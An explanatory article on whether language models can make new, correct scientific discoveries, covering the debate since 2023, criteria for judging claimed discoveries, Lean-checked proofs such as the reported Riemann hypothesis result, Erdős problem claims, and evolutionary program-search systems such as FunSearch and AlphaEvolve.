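# Whether language models can produce novel, correct scientific ideas

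## What was said to be missing, and by whom?

Language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since at least 2023, people have argued over whether these programs can produce scientific ideas that are both correct and new, meaning that no earlier publication contains them. The argument began because nobody could point to a discovery that had come from a language model, even though the models had been trained on most of the written record of science.

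### Language models, reasoning and agents

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (weights) in layers, that engineers train to predict text. They cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a document the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training shifts the weights so that the token which did come next gets a higher probability. In symbols, training tries to make the loss

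L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

as small as possible, where xₜ is the token at position t. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his own podcast, described the raw material on the Limitless Podcast in July 2025 as trillions of tokens that people had put on the internet over a few decades. To generate text, the program draws one token from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again. Further training on examples of good answers makes the predictor follow instructions.

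The network has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only so many steps in sequence before it has to produce a token. For a longer calculation, it has to write out intermediate results so that later steps can use them. Reasoning models do this by writing thousands of tokens of working before they answer. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, brought the method into wide use.

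Imitating human text does not by itself teach a model to produce useful intermediate steps, since most people publish only their answers. Engineers therefore added a form of reinforcement learning that trains models on problems with checkable answers. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks each final answer, and the update makes the steps in successful attempts more probable. No human needs to have written the solution beforehand. But the method needs a program that can recognise success, which is easy to write for a sum or a piece of code and very hard to write for a theory of history. *A Bear Case*, a sceptical essay from early 2025, predicts that gains from such training will not spread far beyond subjects where checking is easy.

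An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model's output calls a search engine, a code interpreter or a laboratory interface, and the result goes back into its input for the next step. Some people reserve the word for more capable systems. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, as wanting something close to an employee or an intern. Karpathy thought this would take about ten years.

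The looser kind of agent can already do a lot when a program can check its work. Anthropic, which trains Claude, had dozens of Claude agents write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a small program can check every step. Mathematicians had expected the job to take years, but the agents finished in 11 days, with 13 million lines of code. This was not a discovery, because Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s.

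### Patel's question

Patel raised this with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (8 August 2023). He said the models had memorised more or less everything humans had written down, yet had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". A moderately intelligent person with that much in memory, he argued, would notice that two things cause the same symptom and that a cure lies in the link between them. He asked whether we shouldn't expect the same of the models.

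The question is harder to dismiss than a complaint that no model is Einstein, because Patel asked only for ordinary intelligence applied to a vast stock of facts. If models had the facts but made no discoveries, they lacked either that intelligence or something else.

In the transcript on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Amodei agreed that there had been no "big" scientific discoveries. He said the models had an everyday creativity, enough to write a sonnet in the style of Cormac McCarthy, and attributed the lack of discoveries mainly to insufficient skill. The models were still B or B-minus students, he said, and more scaling (larger models, more data, more computing power) would change that. He said he had no real answer for why their large advantage in knowledge had not already led to discoveries. He guessed that a discovery takes both making connections and a fairly high level of skill, and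 that the models were not quite skilled enough. He thought biology was especially promising because it mostly requires knowing a great many things, whereas physics requires thinking and coming up with a formula.

Amodei's guess has the merit of both explaining the absence in 2023 and making a prediction. It was less accurate about where results would appear, since the best-known results of 2026 are in mathematics, where a broad memory for facts matters less than in biology. When Patel interviewed him again for the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026, Amodei said the underlying technology had advanced as fast as he had expected, give or take a year or two.

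The question was still circulating eighteen months after the first interview. In February 2025 the economist Alex Tabarrok posted it as *Dwarkesh’s Question* on Marginal Revolution, the blog he shares with Tyler Cowen. He recalled his own quip of 2023, that the models probably had made such connections and "we just haven't asked them". He now found that less clear, and passed on Patel's report that nobody had given a good answer. The quip was a serious hypothesis, since a model could hold many connections that nobody had asked it to state, but it became less plausible as the whole explanation with each month in which more scientists did ask.

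Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, made a related complaint in March 2025. He argued that language models fill in blanks between known facts and create no new knowledge, according to a summary on Slashdot. He wanted systems that would question their own training data and ask unexpected questions. *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025), a June commentary from the American policy institute RAND, explains why discovery had become a closely watched test. Models were scoring ever higher on doctoral-level exams, but the questions might have been in their training data. Prize-winning AI art was too much a matter of taste to prove anything. A scientific result that nobody had published could not have been in the training data.

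### "Precisely zero"

Cole Wyeth, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote in *My model of what is going on with LLMs*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 13 February 2025, that language models had never done anything important. Wyeth (2025) said they had proved no theorem that anyone cared about, written nothing that anyone would want to read in ten years, and made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science".

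Wyeth argued that if intelligence were a single quantity, a system that knew more than any human should already have discovered something new. Since none had, he inferred that models lacked some distinct mental function. He suspected that they could not learn efficiently and continually, restructure what they knew in detail, or plan over long periods. He accepted that a perfect predictor of text would have to solve nearly every problem, because the most likely continuation of a hard new question is often its right answer, but he thought training would stall long before models reached that point.

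Commenters led Wyeth to revise part of the mechanism he had proposed. He had written that next-token prediction makes deliberation across tokens essentially impossible. A commenter, hmys, pointed out that the network's internal results at one position stay available at all later positions, so training does reward calculations that help predict much later tokens. Wyeth conceded the point, then took back part of the concession when another commenter showed that the number of layers still limits any single chain of calculation. He kept his more important claim, that nobody knew how to train a model to choose its reasoning steps with a goal in mind. Asked about reasoning models that had been trained to do this with reinforcement learning, he answered that the method would yield better coding assistants but not autonomous discoveries.

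A commenter called AnthonyC raised a different objection, that almost no humans pass this test either. Wyeth replied that almost no humans have read everything, which makes the models' failure more surprising. He added that the models also could not complete a project that would take a mediocre office worker a week, and that a literature review of his own field he had requested from an OpenAI research agent was unusable. AnthonyC asked him to suppose that by the winter a model was the main contributor to a paper in theoretical physics or pure mathematics. Wyeth said this would change his mind completely if the results were true and at least somewhat novel.

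### The call for counterexamples

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, answered Wyeth with a secondhand story. A chemist could not get one step of a synthesis to work and found no help online. He asked a language model, which gave a plausible explanation for the failure and suggested a modified set-up that worked. The idea seemed so ordinary that the chemist assumed the model had picked it up from a web page, but even knowing the details, he could not find it anywhere.

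Demski then opened a separate thread to ask whether anyone could confirm the rumour or supply better cases, provided the insight was not available anywhere else. He thought it plausible that such cases existed, because a model learning to predict text may combine scattered information into a picture of the world, which can contain things no single document states. He cited an experiment in which a model trained only on the distances between an unnamed city and known ones could then identify the city as Paris, though he admitted that the researchers already knew the answer.

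If the chemist's story is accurate, the model produced a small piece of new and correct chemistry. But nobody in the thread could name the chemist, the compound or the model, and failing to find an idea in a web search is weak evidence that it was absent from the training data. People also repeat the one suggestion that worked and forget the others.

The immunologist Derya Unutmaz gave his account under his own name. He studies T cells, the immune cells that attack tumours but become exhausted, or stop working well, inside solid ones. He asked o1-pro, a more expensive version of o1, for ways to study and overcome this exhaustion in 3D-printed breast tumour tissue, and told it to borrow from Battle Royale video games, in which players fight until one is left. The ninth idea, which left him in awe, was that T cells should face escalating challenges, and that current therapies may exhaust them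 by stimulating them too often.

Unutmaz is well placed to judge what is new in his field. Participants in Demski's thread noted that he was also an OpenAI enthusiast with early access to its models, and asked whether the suggestion had solved a standing problem or had worked when anyone tried it. The account reports no experiment. It also shows that Unutmaz supplied the tissue model, a list of candidate technologies and the analogy with the games, and picked out the idea that impressed him.

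A third case, a mathematics paper by Ghrist, Gould and Lopez, was better documented. Its authors credited language models with an interesting conjecture and with a clearer proof of it than their own, which the models had not seen. They had also picked that proof out from many wrong ones. One participant argued that credit for such results belongs to both the humans and the models, since human mathematicians also think up five half-baked ideas and reject four. The participant added that if observers give humans all the credit until a model can do the whole job, that ability will seem to appear suddenly, even though they could have seen it coming. Wyeth said the example moved him slightly, but he objected that humans had proved the result first, that it might not be new, and that the authors seemed to be testing the technology more than using it to save work.

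Months later he still thought the collection weak, and was surprised that nobody had found anything better, since even a random search through ideas should yield more. The cases were unconfirmed or untested, or a person had done most of the work. In the thread, he gave his own standard as the production of conceptual knowledge, and said that a proof of any open mathematical conjecture would meet it, as long as nobody had constructed the conjecture for that purpose.

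### Three claims under one name

Much of the disagreement came from treating three different claims as one. "Precisely zero" means that no new and correct scientific idea has ever come from a language model. Even one trivial case would refute that, and the chemist's modified set-up would be enough if someone could document it. Few people in the discussion were willing to defend this claim for long.

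Amodei agreed that there had been no big discoveries, and Wyeth wrote that models had done nothing important. Both claims were about significance, so a repaired synthesis does not refute them. Refuting them requires a result that specialists wanted before any model produced it, which is why Wyeth's condition about open conjectures is fair.

The remaining claim concerns reliability and independence. One participant in the discussion thought it obvious that models had produced some insight somewhere, and asked instead whether anyone could get them to generate and recognise insights unaided, at the rate of human scientists. An isolated success could be luck, so a famous proof does not settle this either way. One would need to know how many attempts failed, who chose the problem and who spotted the right answer among the wrong ones. Demski observed that this claim was a more sensible basis for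 Wyeth's forecasts, but was not what Wyeth had written.

The record changed in 2026, when models solved open problems that mathematicians had posed for their own reasons. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge found a proof of the hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with Claude, and that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it on 21 November.

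## What would count as a clear example?

Few reported results are as famous as the Riemann hypothesis, and several have fallen apart once specialists looked at them. A clear example of a discovery by a language model would have five properties:

1. It is new to the world, so no earlier publication contains it.
2. It is correct.
3. It interests specialists, who would want it whoever had found it.
4. The decisive idea came from the model rather than from people.
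5. Nobody picked it out of a mass of unreported failures.

A result can have only some of these properties. The chemist's repaired synthesis was useful and apparently correct, but nobody could show that it was new.

### New to the world

The usual evidence for novelty is a literature search that finds no earlier version of the idea. A single earlier version refutes a claim of novelty, but no search can prove it, because the result may appear in an old paper under different terminology.

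Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left thousands of problems scattered across more than a thousand papers. In 2023 the English mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website that lists each as open or solved, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. In October 2025 a mathematician named Sawhney, who had been trying out ChatGPT for literature searches, typed in one of the problems and got back a reference. He and Mark Sellke, who was on leave from academia to work at OpenAI, then used it to find published solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to 11 others, according to Scientific American.

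On 12 October Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted that GPT-5-pro had "solved" problem 339 by finding that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. Sellke then reported the other finds and described the problems as "listed as open", as quoted in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. The Decoder reported that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems and said they had been open for decades.

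Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". In remarks reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025), he explained that "open" on his site means only "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it". GPT-5 had found papers that he did not know. Weil deleted his post, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the affair embarrassing (Ha, 2025, *OpenAI’s ‘embarrassing’ math*). In *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) accused the model of presenting answers from the internet as its own. That seems unfair, since the model had supplied references. People introduced the false claim when they replaced "listed as open" with "unsolved". The searches were useful. After October, AI tools helped to get about 100 problems marked as solved, mostly by finding old papers.

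A rediscovery is harder to spot when the model writes out a proof without citing anything. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a solution to problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from a model. A few hours later, another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős had settled the question. Problem 397 looked new for longer, and two separate AI efforts found the same counterexample before somebody noticed that the problem closely resembled one from the 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team.

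*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes one of those efforts. In December 2025, the team ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent, on all 700 problems then listed as open on Bloom's site. Searching for earlier solutions took them longer than checking the mathematics, and their count of new solutions fell from nine to five as earlier work came to light. They think it highly plausible that, years ago, people also found the remaining five solutions but didn't consider them important enough to publish.

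Another check uses a model's training cut-off, the date at which its training text ends. The model cannot have learned an idea in training from a paper that appeared later. The check fails if the model can search the web, if the company kept training it after the stated date, or if the idea had already circulated in a talk or a forum post. First Proof, a test that mathematicians build from their own research, avoids most of these difficulties because its contributors have solved the problems but never posted the solutions online. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, used problems that were still open and gave the models a library of papers up to 2022 but no internet access.

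If material is older than the cut-off, a model may reproduce it from its training text without attribution. Feng and colleagues call this "subconscious plagiarism". They scanned Aletheia's written reasoning on three rediscovered solutions to make sure that it had not taken them directly from the published versions, but they could not rule out that it had picked them up indirectly.

The prompt can also supply ideas, as it did with the video-game analogy in Unutmaz's case. If such an idea is unpublished, no literature search will find it. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that after OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems in August 2026, researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas came from their own unpublished work.

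*From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a stricter experiment proposed by the mathematician Peter Sarnak. He would ask a theorem prover to prove or disprove the Ramanujan conjecture, which mathematicians proved long ago, using only its elementary statement and no outside data or theory. Success would rule out copying, but failure would prove little, since no human mathematician works without other people's theory either.

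### Correct

In mathematics, a program such as Lean can settle most of the question of correctness. A person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's language. *The Math Is Haunted*, an introduction for beginners, starts with the theorem that 2 = 2, which is written as a name, a statement and a proof. The proof needs only the rule that everything equals itself. For a longer theorem, the person or model writes commands such as "split into two cases" or "apply this earlier theorem". Lean expands these into a complete proof in which every step applies a rule of logic, an axiom or an earlier theorem.

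The kernel then checks each step and rejects the proof if any step does not follow. Lean treats a statement as a type, much as other programming languages treat "whole number" as a type, and treats a proof as an item of that type. To check a proof, the kernel works out the item's type and compares it with the statement. The result does not depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it.

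Authors can still cheat or make mistakes. Lean allows the word "sorry" as a placeholder for a missing proof, and it allows new axioms, including false ones. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore tells authors to print the list of axioms their theorem depends on, which should include only Lean's three standard ones. The kernel also can't detect when a statement's name is misleading. *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can define a complicated statement unrelated to Riemann's conjecture, name it TheRiemannHypothesis and prove it.

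On 12 November 2026 the Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, published four criteria for accepting a proof checked in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applies them to Alpöge's proof:

- The formal statement is a correct translation of the conjecture.
- The whole library of code compiles without errors.
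- The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
- The proof is valid according to Lean's kernel and other proof checkers.

Programs can test everything on this list except the translation. Comparator, for example, keeps a trusted copy of the statement that the submitter cannot alter, and accepts a submission only if it proves the identical statement from permitted axioms. People who know both Lean and the subject still have to judge whether the translation is faithful.

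Kernels can have bugs too. According to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*, a bug in the summer of 2026 briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open question about whole numbers. The kernel has versions in several programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another, as the Hindustan Times explains.

Models often give valid arguments that solve the wrong problem. Feng and colleagues graded 200 of Aletheia's answers, written in ordinary mathematical prose, and found 137 fundamentally flawed. Of the 63 technically correct answers, only 13 addressed the problem Erdős intended. The other 50 solved an unintended reading of it, often a trivial one. *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a site that publishes models' attempts at open problems, labels such an answer a "technicality".

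A formal proof may also differ from the prose published with it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that in October 2026 a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed such a difference in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, although Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution.

Laboratory science has no equivalent of the kernel that checks a formal proof. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) describes a gradient in how easily work can be checked, in which anyone can run a program or repeat a calculation if its code survives, but only experts can judge where a physical approximation holds. The closest thing to a check on an experiment is replication, in which another group repeats the work with its own materials, which can take months. A replication can fail because a batch of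 cells differed or succeed because both groups made the same mistake, so confidence in a laboratory result grows gradually.

### Of interest to specialists

RAND points out that it is easy to produce a correct new finding that nobody wants, for example by chaining together several well-known facts. The best evidence of interest comes from papers published before the result, in which specialists posed the problem, tried to solve it and found only partial answers. Later evidence comes from what specialists do with the solution. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, describes a sequence in which mathematicians verify a solution, explain it clearly, accept it and finally include it in textbooks.

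A correct result can stall early in that sequence. In November 2026 five physicists confirmed that OpenAI's Lean code matched one part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

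A famous name can make a result seem more important than it is. Feng and colleagues found five new solutions to problems posed by Erdős, but judged that none deserved a research paper on its own and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students. The Jacobian conjecture is also well known, and Alpöge disproved it with Claude in July 2026 for three or more dimensions, but Liu notes that experts care mostly about the two-dimensional case, which remains open.

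Journalists cover some results mainly because a machine produced them, which also makes a result's importance harder to judge. One useful test is whether specialists would care about the result if a person had produced it. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, applied this test after an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture on the unit distance problem in May 2026. Quanta Magazine quotes him as writing that he would have recommended acceptance without hesitation if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*.

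### Traceable to the model

Even when a model writes every line of a proof, people choose the problem, word the prompt, select one output from many and check it. To establish who supplied the decisive idea, one needs the whole exchange, including abandoned attempts, and such records are often missing. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that the users behind the announced results are probably sophisticated mathematicians, and that without the prompts nobody can tell how far those users steered the search.

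The origin of an idea is easier to establish when the user is less expert. Price says he does not know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he obtains. He and Barreto learned to present problems as easier than they were, because GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that the answer was unknown. Price would also give each solution to a fresh copy of the model for criticism, repeating this until the result looked workable. These steps were human contributions, but the mathematical ideas are very unlikely to have been Price's.

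Terence Tao and others keep a public wiki of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. Describing even one case accurately requires many qualifications. In January 2026, Tao wrote that AI had solved problem 728 "more or less autonomously" after some feedback on a first attempt. He said the solution fit the spirit of the problem, as users of Bloom's site had reconstructed it. He added that nobody had found the result in the literature, although similar results with similar proofs exist.

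Feng and colleagues sorted their 13 results into four classes:

| Class | What the model did | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | Found the first known correct solution | 2 |
| Partial AI solution | Found the first known correct answer to one part of a problem | 3 |
| Independent rediscovery | Found a correct solution that people later located in the literature | 3 |
| Literature identification | Found that a published solution existed | 5 |

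This scheme has no category for solutions that a person and a model worked out together. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) instead grades systems from 0 to 5 by how much people intervene. At level 0, a system performs only the calculations and searches that people request. At level 3, it chooses and runs experiments on a question that people have set, and at level 5, it finds important problems and pursues them without human intervention. The levels do not measure scientific merit. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which deals with information theory, records autonomy, checking and writing separately and declines to assign credit.

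Some people think it is a mistake to look for a discoverer at all. James O'Donnell reported their view in MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* in September 2026, after Anthropic had credited 950 Claude agents with a finding in molecular biology that some biologists disputed. AI companies present their systems as discoverers rather than as instruments like microscopes, but these critics think new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing stock of tools. Similarly, *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (April 2026) conceded that one could still credit every joint discovery in mathematics to the people and treat the AI as their tool.

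The objection that discovery is collective is correct, but it applies equally to human discoverers, and scientists still record who had which idea. If a transcript shows that the decisive step first appeared in the model's output, and nobody had put it in the prompt, the model supplied that step, whether or not we call it a discoverer. The comparison with a microscope also fits badly when the output is a complete argument, because people have to interpret what they see through a microscope themselves.

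In June 2025 a RAND commentary predicted years of dispute over scientific ideas from language models. Researchers would pass ideas through models so often that nobody could say how much credit a model deserved. Some experts would call the results groundbreaking and others would call them obvious, partly because taste and fashion influence what a field considers important, and outsiders would be unable to tell who was right. These reasons still apply to suggestions that come up in conversation, but they apply less to the unit distance result, which arrived within a year of the commentary and answered a question that specialists had studied for decades.

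### Not picked from unreported failures

If a company tries thousands of problems and announces only the ten it solved, outsiders can't tell how often its model fails. Adamczewski and Bloom call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". Choosing the problems beforehand and reporting every attempt avoids this. Adamczewski and Bloom did that with 68 Erdős problems, which Bloom had chosen for their interest and difficulty, allowing $300 per problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and four other AIs scored zero.

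By contrast, Tao reports that in the second round of First Proof, at least one of four systems gave an acceptable answer to seven of the ten problems. First Proof's problems already had short proofs, whereas most of Bloom's had gone unsolved by specialists for decades and required an answer in Lean. A success rate therefore means little without a description of the problems.

OpenAI did report how many problems it had attempted, about 4,000, when it released 722 manuscripts in October 2026. But about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release, and three withdrawals and fourteen revisions followed within days, according to Liu.

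Unreported failures do more harm with some methods of checking than with others. A formal proof is valid however many attempts failed before it, and the failures only lower one's estimate of the model's reliability. In a laboratory, failures can make the result itself doubtful, because a test that sometimes gives false positives will eventually produce one if people try enough ideas. Scientists seldom publish their failures, and *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) warns that models trained on the published record inherit its bias towards positive results.

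### An invented case

Suppose a kidney specialist asks a model which existing medicines might slow the growth of cysts in an inherited disease. She tells it she suspects the cysts grow because their walls pump in fluid. The model lists 200 medicines. She tests 20 of them on cells, and one, an old cough medicine, slows cyst growth.

Her literature search finds nothing. Then a colleague remembers that the medicine used to have another name, and a search under that name turns up a paper from the 1980s on how it reduces fluid secretion in the gut. Nobody seems to have tried it on kidney cysts, so the use is new, although the mechanism was already known.

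The experiment is weak evidence by itself. If every test has a 5% chance of a false positive and all 20 medicines are useless, the chance of at least one apparent success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A second laboratory therefore repeats the test on the cough medicine alone. A useless medicine would pass this independent test only 5% of the time, so the result becomes credible when the medicine works again.

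Specialists have wanted a cheap treatment for years, but they will lose interest if the effect does not carry over from cells to patients. The transcript shows that the doctor supplied the idea about fluid, chose the 20 candidates and ran the experiments, while the model suggested the medicine. If she publishes all 200 suggestions and the 19 failures, readers can judge how good the list was, but they still won't know how many other doctors asked a similar question, got nothing useful and didn't report it. She can defend the narrow claim that, given a suspected mechanism, a model named a medicine that nobody was known to have tried against this disease, and that the medicine slowed the growth of cysts in cells in two laboratories.

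## How do language models find better algorithms and designs?

A computer can often test a new algorithm in seconds, while a kidney specialist needs weeks to test one medicine on cells. Since 2023, researchers have used this speed by having a language model write thousands of versions of a program, scoring them with a second program, and keeping the highest-scoring ones. Several of the earliest documented results from language models that were both new and correct came from these systems.

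### The evolutionary loop

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains the method with the problem of finding a network of 50 points that has as many links as possible but no triangles and no closed loops of four links. The traditional approach starts with a random network, adds or removes one link at a time, and keeps each change that raises the score. It tends to get stuck at a mediocre network that no single change improves.

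A language model can instead search among programs that build networks. A person supplies a description of the task, a crude starting program and a scorer, and then the loop runs:

```
store = {starting program and its score}
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent, examples = pick programs from store, favouring high scores
    change = language_model(task, parent, examples, their scores)
    child = apply change to parent
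    score = scorer(child)
    add child and score to store
return the best program in store
```

The model reads the parent program, a few other good programs and their scores, and writes a change, such as a replacement for six lines. A computer runs the changed program to produce a network. The scorer then counts the network's links and subtracts a penalty for forbidden shapes. The store keeps some varied, lower-scoring programs as well as the highest-scoring ones, because the best early program may not lead to better ones.

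The new material comes from the model's proposals. The scorer can reject a bad program but can't write a better one, and the store only returns what the model wrote earlier. The loop can build up small improvements over thousands of rounds, so no single proposal has to contain the whole discovery.

Searching among programs also helps because good mathematical objects often have short descriptions. The best network in this example, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, is easy to write as code, while the many mediocre networks may not correspond to any simple program. Georgiev and colleagues usually had the model write programs that search for an object within a time limit, say 100 seconds. One slow call to the model then starts a fast search through millions of candidates. The model may write only the program that finds the new object, and not the object itself.

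### FunSearch and cap sets

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Nature* in December 2023, was the first prominent system of this type. Its best-known result concerns cap sets. There are 3⁸ = 6,561 lists of eight digits that use only 0, 1 and 2. A cap set is a collection of these lists in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be.

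The largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points before FunSearch found one with 512. There are about 10¹⁹⁷⁵ possible collections of points, too many to try them all. FunSearch's language model rewrote one short function, which gave each point a priority. Fixed code written by people then went through the points in order of priority and added each one that formed no line with any two already chosen. The result does not show that 512 is the maximum.

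FunSearch used small models trained only on code, could change 10 to 20 lines, and needed millions of samples from the model.

### AlphaEvolve and the 48 multiplications

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced a successor, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), that can change whole files of code. It combines two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one that makes many proposals and a stronger one that makes fewer but better ones. It can work with thousands of samples, fewer than its predecessor needed.

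The result that drew the most attention was AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers, with 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The method works for complex numbers, which include the square root of −1. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix of 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

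A method of this kind is a list of products

m₁, m₂, …, m₄₈, where each mᵣ = (weighted sum of entries of A) × (weighted sum of entries of B),

and each entry of the answer is a weighted sum of the m's. To find a method, one has to find the weights. The team started from a standard program that adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the error. Over 15 mutations the model gave that program a different optimiser, random noise to help it explore, and a penalty that pushed the weights towards whole and half numbers. The scorer rounded the weights before checking them, so that a tiny numerical error could not pass for a success.

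Google DeepMind (2025) described Strassen's algorithm as the best previously known in this setting. That needs a qualification, because in 1968 Shmuel Winograd had published a trick based on the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

The product x₁x₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix and y₁y₂ only on a column of the second, so one can calculate each once and reuse it. For 4×4 matrices this takes 32 mixed products, plus 8 products for the rows and 8 for the columns, which again makes 48 multiplications. Two years later Waksman reduced the number to 46.

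These older methods assume that xy = yx, which holds for numbers but not for blocks, so they can't be applied recursively to a matrix's blocks as Strassen's can. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications existed but do not work recursively. Their claim to the first improvement in 56 years is correct for recursive methods over the ordinary or complex numbers, but not for 4×4 matrices of numbers in general. An earlier DeepMind system, AlphaTensor, had reached 47 multiplications, but only in binary arithmetic. In June 2025 Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic published a 48-multiplication method that needs no complex numbers.

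Recursive methods speed up multiplying very large matrices. With 49 multiplications, the work for n×n matrices grows roughly as n to the power 2.807, and with 48 the power falls to about 2.792. Theorists had already proved that a power of 2.3713 is possible. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, a 2026 survey of public records of discovery, reports that every step towards that figure was a human proof.

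AlphaEvolve also improved a record for the kissing number, the largest number of non-overlapping spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. This number is 6 for coins on a table and 12 for balls in ordinary space. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593.

Google also applied the system to its own computers. A short formula for assigning jobs to machines recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, which would otherwise stand idle. A rule for cutting large matrix products into pieces gave a 23% speedup in one program used to train Gemini and shortened total training time by 1%. Other edits sped up an attention calculation, a core operation in language models, by 32%. The evidence is strongest for the scheduling formula, because Google measured the saving after deploying the formula across its data centres.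 AlphaEvolve also made a minor improvement to a chip design by removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, but Google's ordinary design tools independently caught the same saving at a later stage.

### How often the loop succeeds

Google DeepMind had not released AlphaEvolve to researchers outside the company when it appeared, as Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* noted, so outsiders had to rely on the developers for its success rate. Novikov and colleagues reported that on more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

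In November 2025, Bogdan Georgiev and Adam Zsolt Wagner of Google DeepMind, working with Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, published a fuller test of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. They reported every result, even for problems they had tried only briefly. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on eight. Mathematicians know or suspect that several of the old records are optimal, so some of the 36 ties may be impossible to improve.

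These proportions don't apply to mathematics as a whole. Most of the problems were to find an object that makes some number as large or as small as possible, which is the task AlphaEvolve's developers built it for. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. The team spent a day or two on each, often working outside its own specialities.

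People did more than provide the scorer. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the problem was using it, and that good advice in the prompt almost always improved the result. In one experiment, they asked it for small Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a finite plane such that every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. In a plane of q² points, where q is a square, the best known sets leave out about q^(3/2) points. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve left out only about q log q, which is far fewer when q is large. The team then told it that q^(3/2) was achievable, without explaining how. It soon found sets that left out on the order of q^(3/2) points, and eventually matched the best known result. Barreto and Price had a similar experience when they presented Erdős problems to GPT-5.2 as easier than they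 were.

The amount of human work varies a lot. Georgiev and colleagues usually prepared a problem in a few hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes specialists who spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led to valid solutions. The difference probably depends on whether the goal is already a formula, such as a count of the links in a network. If it isn't, a specialist may discover what a good solution has to satisfy only after seeing several bad ones.

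Other groups have since built similar loops that anyone can inspect. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents one that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, so the method does not depend on Google's private software. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* describes how its researchers also used AlphaEvolve to find structures for proofs in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers.

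### Training on a single problem

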